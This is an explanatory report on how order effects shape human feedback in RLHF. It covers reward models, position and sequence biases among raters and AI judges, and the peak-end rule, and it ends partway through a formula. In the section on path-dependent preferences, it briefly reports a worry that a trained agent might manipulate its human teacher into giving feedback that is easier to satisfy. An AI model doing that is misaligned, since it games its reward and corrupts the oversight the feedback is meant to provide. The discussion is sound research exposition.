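# Order effects in human feedback: bias or legitimate preference?

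## How a reward model learns from human feedback, and where order comes in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Designers use it when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour but people recognise it when they see it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot or a tactful answer to someone who is worried. People's judgements often change, though, when the same items or events come in a different order, which is called an order effect. The usual mathematics of RLHF does not account for order effects, so designers have to decide whether a given one is an error that training should remove or a sign of something people care about.

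### From a comparison to a trained system

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the score. Contractors watched two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. They could also call the clips equally good. If they said they could not compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair. Each answer typically took three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A person who compares or scores behaviour to provide training data is called a rater.

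Describing what happens to the raters' choices requires some terms from reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces them with a thermostat. The state is the situation at one moment, here the room temperature. The action is what the system does in that state, here turning the heater on or off. The reward is a number for how good that moment is. In Lambert's example, it is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards. If the room goes from 65 to 69 to 71 degrees, the return is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

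A designer can write the thermostat's reward by hand. For a backflip Christiano and colleagues could not see how to do so, and they trained a neural network to estimate the reward from the raters' choices. That network is the reward model: a model trained on human feedback to predict how good a behaviour is. Raters never supply rewards directly. They supply choices, so the designers need a rule that connects the two, and nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

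P(A chosen over B) = σ(G(A) − G(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

G(A) is the return of trajectory A, the sum of its state rewards, and σ turns any difference in returns into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two returns are equal, each trajectory has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. If A's return is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference, much as an Elo prediction depends on the gap between two chess players' ratings.

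Fitting the model means adjusting its rewards to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, −log σ(G(chosen) − G(rejected)), and adjusts the rewards to reduce it. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model gave the chosen clip an 88% chance of being picked, and about 2.1 if it gave that clip a 12% chance. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, to allow for carelessness.

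The remaining step is ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the reward model scores its behaviour, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In the 2017 experiments, all the steps ran at the same time, and the agent's latest behaviour provided new clips for the raters.

Language models go through much the same process. According to Lambert, developers first teach a model to answer questions, then fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. Developers of current models combine RLHF with other stages, including one in which a program checks whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct, but they still rely heavily on RLHF where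 no such check exists.

### Two assumptions that leave order out

The Bradley-Terry rule is a response model, an assumption about how a rater's preferences produce the feedback that designers observe. Its only inputs are G(A) and G(B), so it assumes that the label does not depend on where or when an item appears, such as which answer was on the left or whether the pair was the rater's third of the day or three-hundredth.

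Suppose raters choose answer A 90% of the time when it appears on the left and 60% of the time when it appears on the right, and the two arrangements are equally common. A then wins 75% of the comparisons. The fitted rewards for the two answers differ by about 1.1, because σ(1.1) is roughly 0.75. The reward model would be the same if raters chose A 75% of the time in both positions, even though raters in the first case were partly responding to the layout of the screen.

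People who work on RLHF know that this is an idealisation. In the textbook chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert points out that designers treat successive labels as independent, even though a person's preferences shift while labelling many examples in a row. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal description of feedback in which every judgement depends on two things the standard formula leaves out: the state of the person giving it, including what they know and how tired they are, and the state of the interface.

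The other assumption sits inside G. The value of a trajectory is the sum of the values of its parts, and a sum is the same in any order. Take a household robot that brings the tea (reward +2), lays the table (+1) and breaks a plate (−4). In clip A the plate breaks at the start, and in clip B at the end:

G(A) = −4 + 1 + 2 = −1

G(B) = 2 + 1 − 4 = −1

The returns are identical, so the rule predicts that raters will split evenly. Even if nine raters in ten prefer A, no choice of the three numbers can bring the prediction closer to 90%, because the two sums stay equal whatever the model assigns to the tea, the table and the plate. The penalty for this pair is therefore the same under every possible reward function, and the pair has no effect on training.

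In real footage, changing the order of events also changes what is visible along the way. In clip A, the broken plate lies on the floor while the robot lays the table and brings the tea. In clip B, the floor is clean until the last moment. To fit the raters' preference for A, a reward model could learn to give credit for shards on the floor, since they are the one thing that distinguishes the states, and this may be worse than learning nothing from the comparison.

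Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that adding up the rewards without discounting amounts to treating the rater as indifferent to when things happen within the clip. Discounting, which multiplies each later reward by a further factor below 1, would make order count, but it can only make later events count less. With a factor of 0.9, the robot's clip A totals −1.48 and clip B, where the breakage comes late, totals −0.34, so B ranks higher. Many raters would presumably prefer A, given the peak-end rule, the finding that people rate a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one.

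Most work assumes that rewards add up and that each depends only on the current state and action, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Such a reward is called a Markov reward, or state-based reward, and it can reflect the past only so far as the current state records it. The summed-reward model fits real raters imperfectly even where order is not the issue. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared it with alternatives on human choices and found that the change in the value of the situation over a clip carried information about people's preferences that the sum did not capture.

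The assumption about adding up mostly does not apply to single answers. As Lambert explains, a language model's reward model usually gives one score to a whole answer rather than adding up scores for its sentences, so the score can in principle differ between an answer that opens with the warning and one that puts it at the end. The assumption does apply where a designer scores the turns of a conversation or the steps of a task separately and sums them. The assumption about labels applies in both cases, because it concerns the rater's situation rather than the thing rated.

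### Three kinds of order

*Presentation order* is the order in which the person giving feedback sees questions, items or candidate answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes the textbook example, in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to judge four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead explained their choice by supposed differences between the stockings.

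*Event order* is the order in which things happen in the behaviour or experience being judged. For example, a neighbour might ask for a ladder and then take it, or take it and then ask. The two actions are the same either way, but most people would be more willing to lend again to a neighbour who asked first.

A *path-dependent preference* is one that depends on the order of the experiences or questions that led to it. For example, two sisters might both have tried milky coffee and espresso in their teens. One started with milky coffee, got used to the taste, and now orders espresso. The other started with espresso, hated it, disliked milky coffee by association, and has drunk tea ever since. Both would now give clear and consistent answers if asked what they prefer.

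We can distinguish these effects by what an experimenter would have to rearrange to produce them. In the stockings example, the experimenter would rearrange the stockings on the table. In the ladder example, they would rearrange the neighbour's actions, which would make it a different trajectory. In the sisters example, they would rearrange the sisters' past and could leave today's choice of drinks unchanged.

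Effects of presentation order and path-dependent preferences can be hard to tell apart, mostly within a long labelling session. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an analysis from survey research of why answers drift over a sequence of questions. Respondents may get better at the task, get tired or bored, or change their preferences as they go, since earlier items may serve as a yardstick for later ones. Fatigue is purely an effect of presentation order. A preference that changes during the session and persists the following week is path-dependent, even though a list of questions caused the change. The data from the session would look much the same in both cases.

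### Bias or legitimate preference

Here, a bias is a systematic difference between the feedback a person gives and what that person values. A legitimate preference is one that a system acting for the person should respect as it stands, even if it depends on order. People can settle whether feedback is biased, which is a question of fact, and still disagree about whether a preference is legitimate, because that is a question about what the system ought to do.

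The definition of bias also assumes that the rater has a true value from which the label can deviate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that often no such value exists. They sort raters' responses into genuine preferences, constructed preferences (formed when the question is asked), artefacts of faulty measurement, and "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no view but must answer. In one public dataset, a rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The sample is small and includes only inconsistent ratings, the classification depends on the researchers' reading of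 the content, and the cases involve repetition rather than order. Still, they show that some labels may not correspond to anything the rater really values. Metz and colleagues also allow that a true reward function might not exist where the standard is taste.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, this can count as a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. They make an exception for variation that tracks features the model should not learn, including presentation order.

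Raters almost never value the order in which responses are presented for its own sake. People who later use the AI system won't see the rater's screen, so they gain nothing when a response is rewarded for appearing on the left. Early and late labels can still differ in quality. A rater who has learned the task by the fiftieth comparison may report her values more accurately than she did on the first, so a designer who only tries to make the two labels match could discard the better one.

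When the order of events changes a rating, whether to remove the effect depends on why the rating changed. The lender who objects that her ladder was taken before anyone asked is reporting a value correctly. A reward model that strips out her objection will train a robot that takes things and asks afterwards, with no reduction in its score. A rater may also rate a clip higher because it happened to end well, then agree on watching it again that the ending had nothing to do with how well the robot did the job. A sum of rewards for individual states leaves out both effects, but only the second is a candidate for removal.

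Path-dependent preferences raise a different difficulty, because the label may match the value exactly. The sister who orders espresso does like espresso, so her feedback is unbiased by the definition above. Yet she would have given the opposite answer if two afternoons in her teens had come in the reverse order. Whether that weakens her preference depends on how much authority a person's history has over what others should do for them. This question is more pressing when the system that learns from the feedback also helps shape that history. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a worry in the literature that a trained agent may have an incentive to manipulate its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. If an AI system chose the order in which someone met her options, the accuracy of her label does not settle whether the system should act on it.

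## When the order of questions or answers changes the label

If raters favor one of the two positions on the screen, a large dataset should show an uneven split. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports such a split in a public Nvidia dataset. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could reject both answers as invalid, but they could not call them equally good. After averaging, the second answer was ahead in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. In the rest, the raters' scores roughly cancelled out.

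Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for this gap of 5.1 points. The answer that raters read last may make a stronger impression, which would be a bias. Or stronger language models may have written more of the second answers, in which case the raters were right. The data don't settle which explanation is correct. Nearly three quarters of the gap comes from pairs where the preference was slight (18.5% against 14.8%). A bias that affects only close calls would produce this pattern, but so would a marginally better model in the second slot. Raters also scored each answer's helpfulness separately, and the second answer scored higher more often (39.3% against 33.9%). But they saw both answers when scoring, so order could have affected these scores too.

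If the whole gap is bias, appearing second adds about 0.13 to a response's reward under the Bradley-Terry rule. When designers randomize the order, each model gets this bonus half the time, so none gains an advantage. But if one model usually appears second, the reward model learns to give the bonus to that model's style, because its inputs don't include the order.

A cleaner test is to show people the same pair again with the answers swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, did this for a random 10% of its comparisons. Human choices matched more than 90% of the time on average, and neither position did noticeably better overall. The mismatches give a rough upper limit on the position effect, since people would presumably also change some of their choices if they saw the pairs again in the same order.

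A much larger study, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), measured position bias in AI judges but not in people. The researchers took 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared, randomly assigned the answers to slots A and B, and asked three AI models to choose. GPT-5.1 chose slot B 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. The models saw the shuffled slots, so their lean toward slot B is real. Human choices split almost exactly evenly between the slots, but this isn't further evidence that people have no position bias. The human raters had answered before the shuffle, so their choices would have split evenly even if they had all picked whatever was on the left.

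In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, the correct answer came second in most of the items the human raters saw, so a preference for the second answer could partly come from raters choosing correctly.

AI judges differ in which slot they favour. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges in several languages, showed the judges each pair in both orders. They picked the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%. Wedgwood and colleagues found the opposite lean. If a slot carried information about quality, we would expect the judges to agree more on which slot was better.

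### Where an item falls in the batch

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a tweet's position in a batch of 50 affects its label. It uses labels from 908 people in the United States, who judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The researchers divided 3,000 tweets into batches at random and shuffled each batch, so position should have made no difference to the labels, but it had a small effect. Raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

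Beck and colleagues suspect that fatigue or boredom caused the trend, but their data can't confirm it. All 15 raters of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so each position had only 60 different tweets. If milder tweets happened to come later, alert raters would produce the same trend. The researchers acknowledge that failed randomisation could explain the result.

The item a rater has just seen may affect her label more than how long she has been working. In an earlier experiment, reported by Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, 1,007 people labelled 20 tweets each. Raters called a group of middling tweets hateful 51% of the time after a less hateful tweet and 33% of the time after a more hateful one. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, in which an ordinary item looks milder next to an extreme one.

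One rater reported a similar effect in their own scoring. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), raters scored texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). This rater thought that after several subjective texts in a row they might have started looking for signs of objectivity, and so scored the next texts as more objective than they would have after objective ones. This is one person's recollection, and the explanation may be wrong, since people who chose between identical stockings also gave reasons for their choices.

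Contrast effects should distort comparisons less than they distort scores. Suppose an excellent answer makes later answers seem 2 points worse. Both answers in the next pair lose 2 points, so the difference between them stays the same, and the Bradley-Terry rule uses only that difference. Fatigue could still distort comparisons, for instance if tired raters skim and pick the longer answer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what happens to a reward model if the rater's condition pushes choices in one direction. They are mainly concerned with strain from distressing material. Suppose raters in their normal state choose a comforting answer over a more measured one 50% of the time, and strained raters choose it 65% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, the share in the dataset is

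0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53

The Bradley-Terry rule turns this into a reward advantage of about 0.12 for the comforting answer. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the advantage, because the new labels contain the same shift.

The last stage of training can enlarge the effect. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving far from its starting point. In the ideal case, a reward advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the penalty's strength. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

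Quality checks based on agreement would miss a shift that most raters share. Wang and colleagues, for example, raised agreement in their dataset from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect, by setting aside outlying ratings and dropping tasks on which raters disagreed. Raters who all lean the same way agree with each other, so their labels would pass such a filter. Shuffling the items separately for each rater spreads the effect of a long session over all the items, but it doesn't remove the average shift.

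Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no preference data of their own, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Their most direct prediction is that raters will favor unconditionally validating answers more as they see more distressing content. Testing this would require records that companies keep private. They also specify what would count against the hypothesis, including data with rater identities that show no drift within sessions. The hypothesis is plausible and its arithmetic is worked out, but it hasn't yet been tested.

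### Which question comes first

Survey researchers have known for decades that swapping two questions can change the answers, and a labelling task is much like a survey. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites the group's 2022 experiment, in which raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when the question about offensive language came first.

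The questions raters saw changed along with their order. The slides by Eckman and colleagues show that raters who started with the offensive language question saw the hate speech question only if they answered yes, so they could not label a tweet hateful but not offensive. Some of the 7.3-point gap may come from hate speech questions that raters never saw.

Kern and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, in which every rater could give both labels to every tweet. They randomly assigned 917 raters to five versions of the task, then trained a separate set of BERT classifiers on the labels from each version. BERT is an older language model that researchers often use for sorting text. The accuracy figures below give equal weight to tweets with and without the label, and come from a common test set with labels from all five versions.

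| Version of the task | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive | Classifier accuracy, hate speech | Classifier accuracy, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 29.6% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 80.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
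| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 69.6% | 79.4% |

Swapping the order of the hate speech and offensiveness questions for each tweet changed the share labeled hate speech by only 1.4 points. The difference was larger when raters answered one question for the whole batch before starting on the other. They called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. Question order and fatigue are hard to separate here because the second pass also comes later in the session.

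The single-screen version has the lowest rates in the table for both questions, rather than rates between those of the two orders. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to remove order effects by showing everything at once. Kern and colleagues suspect that people use this version most in practice, because it takes fewer clicks.

Some of these differences carried over to classifiers trained on the labels. For hate speech, classifiers trained on the two tweet-by-tweet orders agreed at 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The majority labels from those two versions agreed at only 0.54, so training seems to have smoothed out part of the disagreement. Classifiers also predicted labels from their own version of the task no better than labels from the others. One would expect them to do better on their own version if each version had brought out its own coherent idea of hate speech,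 so this result suggests that the versions mostly added noise or changed how readily people said yes.

Kern and colleagues leave open how to interpret the effect of the task's layout. The effect is noise if each tweet has a correct label. But if the labels from different layouts are equally valid, researchers change what "hate speech" means whenever they redesign the screen.

### The argument that these effects are biases

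The case for treating all of these effects as errors is short:

1. The same rater judges the same item, and only the order of presentation differs.
2. Nothing the rater cares about in the item depends on that order.
3. A label that changes with something the rater does not care about misreports what the rater prefers.

This argument is persuasive when a rater compares two answers on one screen. She can read both before she chooses, so she has the same information in either order, and later users never see her screen. A designer who corrects statistically for position therefore discards nothing the rater values.

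If a rater picks the second slot both before and after the answers are swapped, at least one of her labels misreports her preference, but we can't tell which from the labels alone. She may also have no preference between the answers. If the form doesn't allow ties, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, she has to pick one, and the slot may decide which. Neither label is then very informative by itself, but together they give each answer 50%, which is the right result for a tie.

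Order effects are harder to assess when a rater labels a sequence of items. The claim that nothing relevant depends on order treats each item as self-contained, as if a rater knew no more on her thirtieth tweet than on her first. Philosophers have had a version of this dispute. Some argue that intuitions about thought experiments are unreliable because they change with the order in which people consider the cases. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, reply that the principle behind this argument is ambiguous.

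Their title names the distinction that matters for labelling, between updating effects and ordering effects. In an updating effect, as the term suggests, an earlier item changes a person's later judgement by teaching her something. For example, someone who has just read about a landlord who cut off the heating in January may judge a landlord who is slow with repairs less harshly, because she now has a better idea of how bad landlords can be. In a strict ordering effect, two people consider all the same cases in different orders and still disagree at the end because of the order.

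Horne and Livengood argue that order effects don't show intuitions to be unreliable, whichever way the principle connecting the two is read. On one reading, there is good evidence that order changes people's judgements, but this doesn't make the judgements unreliable. On the other, the evidence is weak, and the principle would also discredit deliberation, testimony, memory and perception, which are all sensitive to order in the relevant sense. Because it would rule out nearly everything people know, the principle is a poor basis for throwing out labels.

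The position experiments meet the stricter standard, since the rater has both answers available when she decides. The tweet experiments mostly don't, because raters label each tweet as it comes up and are never asked what they think of it after seeing the whole batch. This matters for the contrast effect of 18 points, because the boundary of "hate speech" is unclear. A rater who starts with a mild tweet has to guess how bad the rest will be, while one who starts with a vicious tweet has a better idea. If both could revise their labels at the end, they might well agree.

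Label changes caused by fatigue can't be defended in the same way, because a rater's tiredness has nothing to do with the tweet. The decline that Beck and colleagues found could come from fatigue or from raters learning how bad tweets get. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) treats the two as separate effects. Learning should happen mostly near the start of a batch, and fatigue should build toward the end. The 2024 analysis can't separate them because it fitted a straight line through all 50 positions.

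### When earlier items improve the label

In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues tested whether order can make labels more accurate. They recorded 28 people answering personal questions, such as which possession they would save from a burning house. After each group of questions, the speakers rated how calm or excited they felt, and how negative or positive. The researchers cut the recordings into 2,574 usable clips, and eight crowdworkers rated each one. Workers heard the clips of an answer in their original order in one condition, and clips from all the speakers in random order in the other.

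Workers who heard the recordings in their original order gave ratings closer to the speakers' own. For recordings made after the university's exam period, the average distance from the speakers' ratings on the calm-to-excited scale was 1.67, against 1.82 for the random order. On the negative-to-positive scale it was 1.12, against 1.20. These gains are modest, but they suggest that removing context can make labels less accurate. Knowing what happened before helps a worker interpret a remark like "I suppose it's fine now".

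The random-order labels did better on the usual measures of quality. Workers agreed with each other slightly more when the clips came in random order. On the negative-to-positive scale, a model that used one clip at a time also predicted the random-order labels better, with an error of 1.13 against 1.20 for the original-order labels. A designer who chose the labels that were easiest to predict, or that raters agreed on most, would have picked the set further from the speakers' own reports. The model seems to have done worse on the original-order labels partly because it lacked the earlier clips. When the researchers added the four previous clips, its error on the calm-to-excited scale fell by 10.5% for the original-order labels and by 4.4% for the random-order ones.

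This comparison is imperfect because the speakers rated a whole section of the recording, not each clip. Workers who heard the clips in order could have let the general mood of the answer influence every rating, which would bring them closer to the speaker's overall rating even if they judged individual clips less accurately. Workers who heard the clips in random order also never heard a connected story, so the groups differed in more than sequence. Still, the experiment refutes the general claim that nothing relevant can depend on presentation order, because what a clip means can depend on the clips before it.

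Defenders of the bias view can reasonably reply that if earlier items help because they contain information, every rater should get that information. Researchers could play the preceding clips before each one, show everyone the same range of examples before the first tweet, and tell raters about both questions in advance. Any remaining order effect would be much harder to explain as learning. Kern and colleagues did some of this with a tutorial that defined both hate speech and offensive language and gave examples, and their tweet-by-tweet order effect was small. That result is consistent with the reply, though their experiment also differed from the earlier one in other ways.

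The standard advice, which Beck repeats, is to present items in random order. That's sensible if the order effect comes from fatigue. But if some raters had information that others lacked, averaging over random orders mixes informed labels with uninformed ones, and it would be better to collect the informed label from everyone.

When the items are unrelated, it's less clear what raters should see first. For the emotion clips, the natural choice is what the speaker had said so far, but a batch of tweets has no obvious equivalent. Whoever picks the opening examples also sets the standard that raters apply afterwards, and Beck points out that guidelines have a lot of influence because so many raters read the same ones. If every rater starts with the most vicious tweets, they may agree more and label less of the rest as hate speech, without getting any closer to the labels they would give after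 seeing every tweet.

In reinforcement learning, the full range of performance may not exist at the start. The people who labelled the first clips in the 2017 Atari experiments couldn't compare them with a competent performance, because the agent hadn't learned to play well yet.

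## When people judge a sequence by its peak, its end or its direction

A rater watches a clip or reads a conversation one moment at a time, but usually gives a single judgement of the whole. Psychologists have found that the most intense moment and the last moment of a pleasant or painful experience predict fairly well how the person who had it judges it overall. This is called the peak-end rule. People don't add up the moments, as a summed reward does, and the length of the experience has little or no effect of its own, which is called duration neglect.

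*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) compares two pictures of memory. If memory were like a film, people could replay an experience and add up its moments, so its length would affect their judgment. If memory is more like a few snapshots, people probably average them, and length has no effect. To test this, the researchers showed 32 students short films without a plot, such as penguins diving off a glacier. The students moved a knob throughout to show how good or bad they felt, then rated each film when it ended. For each film, half the students saw a short version and half saw one about three times as long. The pleasant films averaged 49.7 out of 100 in the short version and 52.9 in the long one, a difference small enough to be chance.

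The long version of a film of a puppy playing with a flower scored slightly lower than the short one. This may be because the students' enjoyment faded. Their knob readings were positive at first but had slipped to just below neutral after 100 seconds.

### The rule as a weighted average

For a painful experience, the rule can take this form:

judged pain = w × peak + (1 − w) × end

Here the peak is the pain at the worst moment, the end is the pain at the last moment, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Most of the studies below weight the two equally (w = 0.5).

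*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment by Varey and Kahneman in which people judged written records of somebody else's discomfort, rated from 0 to 10 every five minutes. People judged the record 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it is the same record with five more minutes of discomfort at the end. The table applies the rule to both records and to a third that reverses the first.

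| Record | Sum | Average | Peak | End | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 8-5-2 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The peak-end rule correctly predicts that people judge 2-5-8-4 as milder than 2-5-8, but so does a plain average of the ratings. This pair shows that people don't add up the ratings, but not that they give the ending extra weight. Reversing a record tests order more directly, because 2-5-8 and 8-5-2 have the same sum and average but different peak-end scores. Across all of Varey and Kahneman's records, people's judgements were very sensitive to whether the discomfort was rising or falling. The peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variation in the judgements, and duration accounted for a further 3%.

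The same formula gives different scores to the two clips from the start of this report, in which a robot brings the tea (+2), lays the table (+1) and breaks a plate (−4). The most intense moment is −4 in both. If the plate breaks first, the last moment is +2 and the score is −1. If it breaks last, the score is −4.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

Kahneman, Fredrickson and their co-authors wanted to know whether people would choose more pain over less. They asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 seconds more while the researchers secretly warmed it to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the longer trial first. All of them expected a third trial, and the researchers let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the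 32 (69%) chose the longer one.

The students had also reported their discomfort second by second, on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, it fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds, from 8.5 to 4.4 on average. If we take 8.5 as the peak, the rule gives the shorter trial a score of 8.5 and the longer one about 6.5, and 17 of these 21 students chose the longer trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief as the water warmed, so the rule gives their two trials about the same score. Six of them chose the shorter trial and five chose the longer one. Both results fit the rule, though the groups are small.

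In a repeat of the experiment without the second-by-second reports, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, bringing the total to 46 of 69, or two thirds. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports a similar result with noise. When choosing which unpleasant sound to hear again, people preferred ten seconds at 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66 decibels over the ten seconds alone. The pattern did not change with a little practice, over a series of ten decisions, five of which compared a longer sound with a shorter one.

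The rule also predicted how patients remembered a colonoscopy. Redelmeier and Kahneman had patients in Toronto rate their pain every 60 seconds and judge the whole procedure afterwards. The average of the worst and final ratings correlated at 0.67 with the overall judgement, where 1 would be a perfect match. Duration correlated at only 0.03, although the procedures lasted from four to 69 minutes. The physicians' judgements of how much pain a patient had suffered followed the same pattern.

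Redelmeier and Kahneman then ran an experiment with 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination was over. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the minutes before. These patients didn't know that anyone had prolonged the procedure, and they remembered the whole of it as less unpleasant than the other half did.

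Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from studies of this kind. The peak-end score correlated with people's overall judgements at 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), so it accounts for about a third of the variation. Duration had essentially no effect. The peak and end predicted judgements better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the overall trend did.

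However, the average of all the moments did about as well as the peak-end score. The two usually rise and fall together, so a high correlation for the peak-end score doesn't show that people ignore the other moments. Scharbert et al. (2025) describe the evidence from outside the laboratory as mixed. Some studies of well-being found an effect only of the peak or only of the end, and some found neither after controlling for the average.

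There is therefore stronger evidence that people average than that they rely on the peak and the end. This matters for reward models because an average, like a sum, ignores order, so a rater who simply averaged would show no order effect. A sum and an average also rank equally long clips the same way, so duration neglect should only distort comparisons between clips of different lengths.

### Was the choice of the longer trial a mistake?

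Kahneman, Fredrickson and their co-authors think so, and they argue from dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some respect. The two cold-water trials are identical for the first 60 seconds. After that, a student in the shorter trial can dry his hand on a warm towel, while a student in the longer one still has his in cold water. If adding pain always makes an episode worse, the shorter trial dominates, and anyone who wanted to avoid pain would have chosen it.

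The evidence suggests that the students had no other reason for their choice. Their comments didn't mention any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Nobody described the last 30 seconds as pleasant, and everyone pulled his hand out as soon as he was allowed to. Relief was greater after the shorter trial. The researchers also doubt that a student who was offered a towel at 60 seconds would have turned it down to enjoy the warming water. They didn't test this, but the offer would be a good test, because someone who valued a gentle ending would turn the towel down.

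The students also tended to say, wrongly, that the longer trial was less cold at its coldest, though this tendency fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On average they also said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall, which isn't clearly an error, since "overall" might mean the average level of discomfort.

Even if the students were mistaken about the pain, a better memory can be valuable. The purpose of the colonoscopy experiment was to make patients more willing to come back if they needed another examination. An extra minute of mild discomfort could be worthwhile if it led to an early diagnosis. The philosopher John Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain if the patient will then judge the whole episode less bad.

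A patient's answer depends on when the doctor asks, so asking doesn't settle the matter. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a nicer memory, but patients who had been through both versions would probably choose the longer one. We usually think that people who have tried both options are the better judges. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should have authority.

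A designer faces the same difficulty when a rater watches two clips and picks the one with the better ending. The rater has seen both clips in full and reports her preference sincerely, but she might give a different answer if someone described to her how the clips differ.

### When adding up the moments is justified

The dominance argument applies only when one episode contains another, so we can't use it to compare a short sharp pain with a long dull one, or to decide whether the order of the moments should count. In a 1997 paper, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin give a more general theory. They distinguish *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a moment feels at the time, from *remembered utility*, which is how good or bad the person later judges the episode to have been. Both are forms of *experienced utility*, as opposed to the value economists infer from people's choices.

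They illustrate the difference with a man with severe amnesia who uses two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. If we went by his choices alone, we would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him. The students in the cold-water experiment had normal memories, but their choices were also a poor guide to how much pain they would feel.

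The researchers then ask how to compute the *total utility* of an episode, meaning how good it really was, from a complete record of instant utility. They propose three axioms:

1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making a moment better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

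Given a technical condition about continuity, these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

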